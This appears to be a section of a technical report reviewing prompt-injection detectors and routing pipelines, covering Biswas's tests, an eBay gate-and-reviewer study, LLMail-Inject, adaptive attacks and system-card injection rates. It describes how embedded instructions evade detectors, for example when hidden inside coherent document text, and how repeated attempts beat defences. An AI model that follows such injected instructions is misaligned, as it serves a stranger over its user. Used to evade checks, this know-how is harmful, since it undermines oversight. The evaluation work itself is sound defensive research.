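Prompt Guard 2's pooled error is even less reassuring than Biswas suggests, because it is only slightly lower than that of a program that detects nothing. The test had 60 attacks among 838 inputs, so a program that gave every input a score of 0 would have had a pooled error of 60 ÷ 838, or 0.072.

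The 0.907 is 1 minus the average score of all 60 attacks, so the average attack scored 0.093. At most 11 attacks can therefore have scored 0.5 or more, and the detector would have missed at least 49 at the default threshold of 0.5. It missed only 13 at the frozen threshold, and caught many of the others only because that threshold was so low.

Biswas calls this figure an attack-conditional calibration error, but it isn't a calibration error in the ordinary sense, because it reaches zero only if every attack scores 1. Even a perfectly calibrated detector can give a missed attack a high severity. If one in 10,000 of the prompts that score 0.0001 is an attack, the scores are exactly right, but that attack gets through with a severity of 0.9999. The 0.907 means that Prompt Guard 2 mostly fails to recognise these attacks, not that its probabilities are wrong by that amount. A low pooled error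 is still no evidence that a detector catches attacks, so a buyer should also ask for its recall.

### Did the missed attacks work?

An attack that the detector misses does no harm if the model doesn't follow it. Biswas gave the 210 BIPIA attacks to two small open models with no other defence, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and asked them to summarise each document. For some categories, a program checked whether the attack had worked, for example by looking for emoji or a scam link. For the rest, another language model judged the result. The attacks worked 41% of the time on the 7B model and 43% on the 3B model. The same effects almost never appeared in summaries of documents without an injection.

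| Detector | Target model | Success rate of missed attacks | Success rate of caught attacks | Share of working attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | 7B | 38% | 46% | 64% |
| | 3B | 43% | 43% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 7B | 44% | 37% | 60% |
| | 3B | 41% | 45% | 53% |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 7B | 42% | 27% | 97% |
| | 3B | 44% | 18% | 98% |

For Protect AI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard 2, missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones, so there is no sign that these detectors missed mainly the attacks that fail anyway. The 22M model caught only 11 of the 210 attacks, too few for a useful comparison.

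Biswas calls the missed attacks that worked "working exploits", which is a strong term for some of them. The emoji instructions succeeded every time on both models, and these 30 attacks account for about a third of all the successes. A summary with emoji in place of words shows that a stranger can control the output, but it does less harm than a scam link or a leaked password. Biswas argues that more damaging attacks could use the same kind of override. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

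The success rates would also differ on other models. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, added injections to tasks involving industrial documents, such as safety data sheets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed 89.7% of them, while a Claude Sonnet model followed 10.7%. The same missed injections would therefore do less harm in an application built on a more resistant model.

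However, a newer or larger model isn't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection against agents, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs but the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The Claude model in Watson and colleagues' test followed 45% of the instructions to falsify information, a far higher share than for any other kind of instruction.

### Harmful wording or placement in a document?

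To find out why the detectors miss indirect injections, Biswas varied two things separately. The instructions were either harmful or behaviour-changing, and they appeared either alone or inside a document. These are the average scores:

| Detector | Instruction | Alone | Inside a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Behaviour-changing | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| | Harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Behaviour-changing | 0.001 | 0.005 |
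| | Harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | Behaviour-changing | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| | Harmful | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction to a language model is more suspicious inside a customer's e-mail than in a chat window, so a detector that handles indirect injection well should give it a higher score in the e-mail. None of the three detectors raised the score by a useful amount. With Protect AI's detector, placing a behaviour-changing instruction in a document cut the score to about a seventh of its original value.

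Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either ordinary document text or meaningless padding. Protect AI's detector gave an average score of 0.007 with the document text and 0.600 with the padding, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the earlier drop. Harmless, coherent text seems to hide the instruction. deepset's early models had a similar weakness with prompts that mixed an attack with a legitimate request. Prompt Guard 2 scored Biswas's instructions near zero whatever surrounded them.

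Biswas concludes that the detectors react to harmful content instead of recognising that someone has inserted an instruction. There is good evidence that they fail to recognise inserted instructions, but not that they react to harmful content. Protect AI's detector gave harmful instructions a lower score than behaviour-changing ones when they appeared alone. Prompt Guard 2 86M scored harmful instructions higher, but still only about 0.1.

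Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* defines an attack narrowly, as an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. A request to answer in emoji contains no such attempt, and neither does a typical scam message. This suggests a simpler explanation for Prompt Guard 2's misses, that the model may not have been trained to treat such messages as attacks. Another of Biswas's experiments, which added to each attack a sentence telling an LLM judge how to answer, fits this explanation. The judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%, but Prompt Guard 2 86M's fell from 55.7% to 4.3%, presumably because the added sentence sounded like an explicit injection.

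Some of the misses in the main test, especially in long tables, may simply be due to truncation. The detectors read only the first 512 tokens, and Biswas put the instructions at the end, so in a long document the detector might never have received the attack. Biswas rules this out with a check of 250 inputs, which had a median length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206. But the check may have measured the instructions without their documents, because 19 tokens is too short for almost any e-mail with an instruction added, and 250 is the number of instructions in BIPIA, not the number of attacks in the test. Truncation can't explain the results of the padding experiment, where 600 characters of ordinary text are well within the limit.

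Biswas did not plan the wording-and-placement experiment in advance and says it needs repeating with other detectors and datasets. The main test, planned to compare miss rates with severity, also relies on BIPIA alone for indirect injection.

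## The eBay study of allowing, blocking and escalating

Escalating a wider range of scores would catch more of the attacks that detectors confidently miss, but it would also give the second reviewer more prompts to read. In a test that Lan and colleagues at eBay published in October 2026, missing at most 1% of attacks required escalating more than 91.8% of all prompts.

### The gate and the reviewer

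The study's pipeline has two stages. A fast detector, which the researchers call the gate, estimates the probability that each prompt is an attack. The gate allows prompts with low probabilities, blocks those with high probabilities and escalates the rest to an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose decision is final.

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples uses this pipeline with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9. A question about a late parcel scores 0.02 and goes straight to the assistant. A prompt that scores 0.97 is blocked by the gate. A student's question about how prompt injection works scores 0.40, so it goes to GPT-5.5, which adds about four seconds to the student's wait.

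Lan and colleagues tried three gates: the 86M and 22M versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a new commercial model. They also tested GPT-5.5 as a detector by itself. They compared three sets of instructions and chose one under which GPT-5.5 returns a probability, a yes-or-no decision and a short rationale. GPT-5.5 therefore writes its probability as text, whereas Prompt Guard 2 computes one from its logits.

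### Jev, a model trained to give probabilities

TypeSafe, a San Francisco company, released Jev in September 2026. Its founder, Almeida (2026), describes Jev in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* as a model for making decisions inside software. Jev reads text and returns values from a set the developer has defined in advance, rather than writing text of its own. Almeida argues that a model that gets a task right 95% of the time still can't automate it without some sign of which answers are wrong.

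According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev can choose from a list, rate something on a scale, or estimate whether a statement is true. For the last, it returns a single number from 0 to 1, which a gate can use as an attack probability.

According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe trains Jev to be well calibrated, using a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Almeida names jailbreak detection as one use for Jev, so the eBay team tested it on a task close to one its maker recommends.

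*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) had already given some reason to doubt that Jev's probabilities would be accurate. It notes that TypeSafe had judged Jev against the predictions of larger models, not against correct answers. In Islam's own test, Jev had to identify what each customer wanted. It was right 79.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 88.1%. Of the answers it gave with a confidence of 1.0, 97.5% were correct, compared with only 44% of those between 0.6 and 0.7. Islam also cites an audit of Texas police crash reports in which Jev was not confident enough.

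Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that such disagreements are unavoidable because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Molas uses spam as the example, but the argument applies equally to injections. Half of the messages that discuss overriding instructions might be attacks at one company, and almost none at a firm that trains security staff. Jev gives the same text the same probability at both companies, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

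Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, worries instead that Jev returns a number without a reason, so an operator can't tell from its output why it blocked a customer. GPT-5.5 does give a reason, although Willison cautions that a language model's explanation of its own decision may not be accurate.

### The test prompts

The final test drew on four public collections:

| Source | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
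|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (instructions planted in documents) | 36,075 | 53 |
| PIDS-Bench | 5,380 | 5,488 |
| Tensor Trust (attacks by players of an online game) | 526 | 0 |
| NotInject | 0 | 89 |
| Total | 41,981 | 5,630 |

Lan and colleagues tuned the system on prompts separate from the 47,611 used for testing. They used 1,000 to choose the judge's instructions, 2,000 to adjust the gates, 1,000 to adjust the reviewer and 1,000 for a trial run. They then froze every setting before the test. This avoids the common mistake of picking a threshold that happens to suit the test prompts, which makes results look better than they should.

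It doesn't make the test representative, though. Attacks make up 88% of the prompts. BIPIA supplies 86% of the attacks, and 97% of the harmless prompts come from PIDS-Bench. In about 84% of the pairs behind the AUROC, the attack comes from BIPIA and the harmless prompt from PIDS-Bench. A detector could rank many of these pairs correctly just by distinguishing documents from chat messages, the kind of shortcut that Fomin looked for.

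The attacks are also less varied than their number suggests, because BIPIA's 250 instructions each appear about 144 times on average, in different documents and positions.

### Results without a reviewer

Each detector first worked alone:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Attacks missed at 0.5 | Harmless prompts flagged at 0.5 | Average time | Time within which 95% finished |
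|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 8.4% | 17.1% | 13.0% | 3,890 ms | 6,604 ms |
| Jev | 0.871 | 12.5% | 64.9% | 4.8% | 191 ms | 302 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.757 | 1.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 44 ms | 70 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.714 | 0.9% | 90.8% | 14.3% | 46 ms | 76 ms |

GPT-5.5 ranked the prompts best overall. Jev did better at a 1% false-positive rate, but even it caught only one attack in eight, so none of the four could safely block prompts without a second check.

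At a threshold of 0.5, the 86M Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 10.0% of the harmless prompts but only 6.8% of the attacks. The 22M model also flagged a larger share of harmless prompts than of attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the 86M model's recall was 1.2%, about what random scores would achieve and far below the 97.5% Meta had measured.

Both figures can be correct. Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks, while most of the attacks in the eBay test are BIPIA instructions, which the model also handled badly in Biswas's test. Many of the harmless prompts in the eBay test come from a benchmark designed to trigger false alarms. The highest scores therefore went disproportionately to harmless text.

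An AUROC of 0.757 still means that the 86M model ranked most pairs correctly, but it did so mainly among scores far below the default threshold of 0.5. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) illustrates the general problem with a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the usual 0.50 would miss every failure.

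The eBay team measured the speeds on its own setup. Prompt Guard 2 ran on local hardware, while the times for Jev and GPT-5.5 include network delay. Jev's average is well within the 70 to 500 milliseconds Almeida advertises. Jev was about 20 times as fast as GPT-5.5, less than the 40 to 200 times he gives for its speed advantage over frontier models. The 22M version of Prompt Guard 2 was no faster than the 86M version, although Meta found it almost five times as fast on full 512-token inputs. Shorter prompts or different hardware may explain the difference from Meta's result.

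### Temperature scaling

A score of 0.01 seems far too extreme for an attack that the detector missed. Lan and colleagues applied temperature scaling, a standard way to make such scores less extreme, to Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-5.5.

The method works on the raw score from which a detector computes its probability. For Prompt Guard 2, that is the "malicious" logit minus the "benign" one. Temperature scaling divides the raw score by a constant, *T*, before converting it:

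`probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−raw score ÷ T))`

Suppose a detector gives an attack a raw score of −4.5. Without scaling, its probability is 0.011. Dividing by 5 changes the raw score to −0.9 and the probability to 0.289. The same division affects other prompts as follows:

| Raw score | Probability | Raw score ÷ 5 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | 0.011 | −0.9 | 0.289 |
| −1 | 0.269 | −0.2 | 0.450 |
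| 3 | 0.953 | 0.6 | 0.646 |

All three probabilities move towards 0.5, but none crosses it, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change a score's sign. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector therefore misses the same attacks. The order of the probabilities also stays the same, so scaling leaves AUROC unchanged.

The researchers searched between 0.05 and 20 for the *T* that best fitted the probabilities to the labels of the tuning prompts. A *T* above 1 makes a detector less confident, and a *T* below 1 makes it more confident. The invented *T* of 5 roughly matches the scaling of the 86M model, whose missed attacks scored 0.011 on average before scaling and 0.287 after.

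Scaling lowered that model's calibration error from 0.821 to 0.571, close to Jev's 0.541. The scaled classifier also had a better log loss (the cross-entropy described earlier) than Jev. Training a model for calibration therefore had no consistent advantage over adding one constant to an ordinary classifier.

Jev and the scaled Prompt Guard 2 both did worse on this test, in calibration error and log loss, than a program that answered 0.5 to every prompt would have. Such a program would have a calibration error of 0.382, because 88.2% of the prompts are attacks. GPT-5.5 did better, with a calibration error of 0.221. Scaling improved its log loss but raised its calibration error to 0.269.

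A single scaling constant can't suit every kind of prompt. The 86M model correctly gave low scores to most of NotInject's harmless prompts, but scaling raised their average score from 0.07 to about 0.30. Scaling also lowered the average for Tensor Trust's attacks, most of which the model had detected, from 0.82 to 0.66.

Lan and colleagues did not scale Jev's probabilities because they wanted to know whether a customer could use them as supplied. They acknowledge that Prompt Guard 2 was adjusted to the target data and Jev wasn't. The adjustment might have helped Jev too. In Islam's banking test, a temperature fitted on just 50 labelled messages cut the typical calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 hardly reduced it further.

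Scaling can change which prompts a gate escalates if the operator keeps the same cut-offs. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, the attack in the example would pass with its unscaled score of 0.011 but go to the reviewer with its scaled score of 0.289. The operator could get the same result without scaling by moving the cut-offs to about 0.001 and 0.999. Either change gives the reviewer much more to read without giving the gate any new information about the prompt.

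### Escalating nine prompts in ten

To see how much escalation each gate needed, Lan and colleagues started with the prompts whose scores were most uncertain and sent steadily more of them to the reviewer. They recorded the point at which the whole system first missed no more than 1% of attacks:

| Gate | Prompts escalated | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
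| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 91.89% | 0.998% | 40.6% | 3,713 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 92.45% | 0.998% | 43.7% | 3,734 ms |
| Jev | 92.55% | 0.943% | 45.8% | 3,885 ms |

The rows for Prompt Guard 2 apply with or without temperature scaling, because scaling doesn't change which prompts are the most uncertain. The researchers give no confidence intervals and advise against treating differences of less than a percentage point between gates as meaningful.

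Much of the escalation happened because the gates missed so many attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the 86M model missed 39,119 attacks, but the target allowed only 419 misses. The reviewer therefore had to receive at least 38,700 of these attacks, or 81% of all the prompts in the test.

Jev missed 27,231 attacks, so escalating 56% of the prompts could have been enough if those attacks had been escalated first. But escalation starts with the prompts Jev is least certain about, and many of the missed attacks had low scores, averaging 0.163. Jev was confident that these were harmless, so they came late in the order and far more prompts had to be escalated.

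The pipeline with Jev took 3,885 milliseconds per prompt on average, only 5 milliseconds less than sending everything to GPT-5.5, which removes most of the reason for having a gate. A gate saves time only when it can decide most prompts by itself. If Jev escalated one prompt in ten, the average would be roughly 580 milliseconds (191 for Jev plus a tenth of GPT-5.5's 3,890).

An operator also couldn't count on hitting the 1% target, because Lan and colleagues found these points using the labels of the test prompts. They present the points as a description of the results, not as settings to copy. They also chose cut-offs for the gates in advance, using the tuning prompts, but they don't report the results for those cut-offs.

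### A reviewer that blocks at 1%

The high rate of false alarms comes largely from the reviewer's threshold. Lan and colleagues prioritised catching attacks and had the reviewer block any prompt with a scaled probability of at least 0.0527. Reversing the temperature scaling, using their reported *T* of 1.591, shows that the reviewer blocked a prompt whenever GPT-5.5's original estimate of the chance of an attack was 1% or more.

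On the 1,000 tuning prompts, this threshold caught every attack but also flagged 98.6% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.5 evidently gave very few prompts a probability below 1%.

A reviewer with that threshold does almost the same as a rule that blocks every escalated prompt, but the rule would take no time. The student who asks about prompt injection would wait four seconds for an almost certain refusal.

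The overall false-positive rate was lower than the reviewer's 98.6% because the gates allowed some harmless prompts without sending them to the reviewer. If the reviewer flagged harmless prompts at the same rate in the final test, the 86M model sent it about 2,300 of the 5,630 harmless prompts and allowed most of the other 3,300. As the share of prompts escalated approaches 100%, the system's error rates approach the reviewer's.

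Raising the reviewer's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss too many attacks to meet the target. At 0.5, GPT-5.5 flagged 13.0% of harmless prompts and missed 17.1% of attacks, so a system that escalated nearly everything would also miss about 17%. A threshold between 0.01 and 0.5 might suit an operator who could tolerate missing 5% of attacks, for example, but the paper doesn't report one.

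The poor results are therefore due to the target and the reviewer as well as the gates. A better reviewer could make escalation much more useful without any change to the gates, although it would still have to check most of the prompts in this test.

### What the cost weights mean

Lan and colleagues also assigned penalties of 1 point for blocking a harmless prompt, 100 for missing an attack and 0.5 for sending a prompt to the reviewer.

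For the 86M model at the 1% target, the points add up like this:

| Outcome | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 419 | 100 | 41,900 |
| Prompts reviewed | about 43,750 | 0.5 | about 21,900 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | about 2,300 | 1 | about 2,300 |
| All | | | about 66,100 |

That is 1.39 points per prompt. Jev's figure is slightly lower, at 1.35, because it missed a few attacks fewer.

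Blocking all 47,611 prompts would have made the application useless, but the total cost would have been only 5,630 points, or 0.12 per prompt, because the test contained so many attacks and so few harmless prompts. Readers can use the cost figures to compare the three gates on this test, but not to judge whether any of them is worth using.

The weights do suggest where an operator might set the cut-offs, provided that the gate's probabilities are accurate and the reviewer makes no mistakes. For a prompt with probability *p* of being an attack:

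- allowing it costs 100 × *p* on average
- blocking it costs 1 − *p*
- reviewing it costs 0.5

To minimise cost, the gate should allow when *p* is below 0.005, block when it is above 0.5, and escalate to the reviewer in between. Calibration matters most at the lower cut-off, where the gate has to distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100. If many attacks score 0.001, the gate will allow all of them.

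Lan and colleagues call the weights illustrative and expect each operator to choose their own. A missed attack on the shop's assistant might give away a discount code, while the same attack on an agent with mailbox access could do far more harm than blocking 100 questions. Reviews may also become cheaper. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes a newer model, Terra, that performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price.

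### Why normal traffic would look different

In the first section's example, 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks. If each detector kept the error rates it had at 0.5, the share of its alarms that were real would collapse:

| Detector | Alarms that are real, eBay test | Alarms that are real, one attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 0.6% |
| Jev | 98% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 84% | 0.07% |
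| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 83% | 0.06% |

Even in the eBay test, flagging prompts at random would give 88%, which is better than either version of Prompt Guard 2.

Under the study's weights, letting all 100 attacks through would carry a penalty of 10,000 points. When tuned to miss 1% of attacks, the best of the three pipelines flagged 41% of the harmless prompts, which would carry a penalty of about 40,500 points, even without counting reviews. The shop would therefore be better off with no detector than with any of these pipelines at that setting.

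The share of prompts escalated wouldn't carry over to normal traffic either. Most of the test prompts are attacks, so the share depends mostly on how the gates score attacks, whereas in normal traffic it would depend almost entirely on how they score harmless prompts. A shop's customers mostly ask about parcels and refunds. Those questions should be easier to classify than the prompts in PIDS-Bench, so the shop might escalate far less than 92% of its prompts, though these results don't show how much less.

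The error rates could also change with the kind of attack. Jev's calibration error was 0.660 on BIPIA but 0.167 on PIDS-Bench, and the pooled figure of 0.541 mainly reflects BIPIA. An application that reads no outside documents would receive few attacks like BIPIA's, so the PIDS-Bench figure would probably be a better guide, although half of the PIDS-Bench prompts are still attacks.

The result for Jev comes from one version of the model and one fixed question. TypeSafe AI recommends asking about separate factors in separate questions and combining the answers in code, which the eBay team did not try. Jev has new competitors, including Perplexity's Decider, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API. Saha compared how well six such models found conversations that had gone wrong in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. Three of them, not including Jev, could reach both 80% precision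 and 80% recall at the same threshold. That task has little to do with injection, so we can't tell from this comparison which model would make the best gate.

Lan and colleagues measured detection and routing, not how much harm the missed attacks would do.

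## What reported bypass rates measure

A bypass rate is the share of attacks that get past a defence, but researchers differ in what they count. Some, including Lan and colleagues, count every attack that gets past the detector, while others count only the attacks that also make a model act. On the same data, the first rate can be 60 times the second.

Bypass rates also depend on whether attackers can revise their attacks and whether the tester measures the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets bypassed at least once.

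### Passing the detector and making the model act

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge recorded each stage of an attack separately. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated e-mail assistant that could read a mailbox and send messages. Participants wrote e-mails meant to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. They knew which defences they faced, received feedback on every submission and were not penalised for failing.

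The challenge ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. In total, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, which included 208,095 different prompts. These are the results of the first phase:

| Stage the e-mail reached | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | 100% |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not flagged as an attack | 180,000 | 49% |
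| Made the assistant call its e-mail tool | 7,200 | 1.9% |
| Sent the right content to the right address | 3,000 | 0.8% |

Someone could quote either 49% or 0.8% as the bypass rate. The 49% figure makes the detectors look worse than they were, because most of the unflagged e-mails had no effect on the assistant. It probably also includes submissions to levels that had no detector, only spotlighting, which marks off the untrusted text in the prompt.

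The organisers also recorded what the assistant did with flagged e-mails. About 21,400 of these would have fully succeeded if they had not been flagged, so the detectors caught 88% of the 24,400 submissions that made the assistant do everything the attacker wanted. This is probably the most useful of the three figures for judging the detectors, though it averages over several detectors.

The assistant called its e-mail tool for 19% of the flagged submissions but 4% of the unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off in which evading the detector makes an attack less effective. Biswas found little sign of this trade-off for two of three detectors, but the attacks Biswas tested came from a fixed list and had not been rewritten to evade detection.

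### One attempt or a hundred

Suppose that each attempt against the shop's assistant has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

`1 − (1 − 0.01)^n`

For 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail against an attacker who tries 100 times:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 200 attempts |
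|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An operator can lower the attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If the shop suspends an account after three blocked attacks, that chance falls from 63% to about 3%, unless the attacker can open new accounts. With indirect injection there may be no account to suspend, since anyone can send the assistant's owner an e-mail.

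Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports a test from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, operated a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 99% by the 24th. The gap probably arises because the 17.8% average combines easy targets with others against which almost every attempt fails. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 57.1%.

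The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the next attempt.

In LLMail-Inject, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, but a much larger share of teams did. The second column below is for one model, GPT-4o-mini, on a level where the attacker also had to extract a figure from another e-mail. The third averages over all levels and includes only teams that eventually succeeded:

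| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success | Recall on a fixed list of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker, a probe | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All of these plus spotlighting | 17% | – | – |

The averages in the third column are rough because a few teams needed far more attempts than the rest. The order of the defences is more informative and is the same in all three columns.

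### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Abdelnabi and colleagues produced the last column of that table after the challenge by running the detectors on 25,323 first-phase submissions that had triggered the e-mail tool. The judge caught 99.4% of them and raised no false alarms on a set of harmless synthetic e-mails. Yet about a third of the teams that tried to beat it on the level above succeeded. Those submissions included attacks that teams had written against other defences, whereas a team facing the judge could keep revising its e-mail until one version worked.

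In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, and no submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences in place. They changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The attacks also seem to have become harder to detect. The text classifier from the first phase caught 60.4% of that phase's attacks but only 42.5% of the second's.

Results also vary between fixed lists of attacks. GPT-5 followed at most 0.2% of the attacks in earlier agent benchmarks, which mostly use templates. It followed 22.8% of the attacks that Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed from their challenge.

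Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Their attacks had success rates above 90% against three detectors (Protect AI's, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% against PIGuard. Success rates depended heavily on the choice of attacker. Against two defences that work by changing the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks had rates above 95%.

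Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defences. PIGuard's lower rate may come with frequent false positives, since it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs in the test described earlier.

These rates also don't predict what an ordinary attacker would achieve, because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They still consider detectors useful, though limited, because detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Meta made much the same case for Prompt Guard. That may be enough protection for an assistant that can only look up parcels, but not for an agent that can send money.

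### Injection rates in system cards

AI laboratories publish some injection rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives results both per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, safeguards |
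|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are probes that screen tool results. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

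Against the stronger coding attacker, the safeguards stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The first figure matters more if an attacker gets one try, and the second if they can keep trying unnoticed.

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, trained on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know the target so well, and repeated attempts make them easier to notice.

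The 56.87% also combines results from two models. When a filter detects a sensitive cybersecurity topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. This happened for about 64% of requests in the test, including all the successful attacks. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests without a successful attack. That is encouraging, but the filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to the older model, and Fable 5.1 might not have resisted them.

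On a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 without injection-specific safeguards in one attempt, and a 1.0% chance in 15. Most of the other companies' models had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts, and the best of them had 9.2%. Anthropic, citing Nasr and colleagues, cautions that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security.

Comparing results across system cards is risky, even when the same company published them. VentureBeat reports that, in a May 2026 card, attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The May test had 129 environments and the September one 110, so the drop from 31.5% to Fable 5.1's 2.64% may not be a twelvefold improvement. Comparing Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, is safer because Fable 5's rate of 6.04% comes from the same September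 test. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. Its system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on prompt injection.

OpenAI reports robustness, where a higher number is better. On October 7, it published scores for GPT-6 Sol with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update to the models' safety documentation. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% on direct injection and 97.13% on indirect injection. If robustness is the share of attacks that failed, 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 24 independent attempts.

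GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is not comparable with Fable 5.1's 56.87% or 0.1%. Anthropic reported both figures for Fable 5.1, and they differ because the attacker and the task differed. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks that arrived through connectors, the links between a model and outside services.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

A bypass rate also depends on the mix of techniques in the test. Suppose 900 of a test's 1,000 attacks are rewordings of one technique, and the other 100 are split evenly among ten other techniques. A detector that recognises only the common technique has a bypass rate of 10%, although it misses ten of the eleven techniques.

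Automated red-teaming tools, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, can produce collections like this. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment by a team from three universities: Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden. The researchers ran two such tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks, and then retrained the model on the successful attacks from each:

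| Tool | Tasks broken | Working attacks found | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% of tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% of tasks hijacked |

The last column is the highest success rate among three attacks that the retrained model had not seen. PISmith found far more working attacks, but the model trained on them was easier to hijack.

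That test had only 40 tasks, so the difference is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and chance could explain some of it. The researchers also chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the original model, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a technique that works, it tends to reuse that technique across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so a tool can pass them without finding a new technique. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early in training.

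This experiment retrained an agent, but repetition should distort a detector's test results in the same way. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough to prevent this. LLMail-Inject's 208,095 prompts all differ in wording, but Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the successful second-phase attacks by technique and found only 12 families. The BIPIA attacks in the eBay test were similarly repetitive.

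PIPETTE, a system built by the team that ran the retraining experiment, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Zorz reports that after this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.
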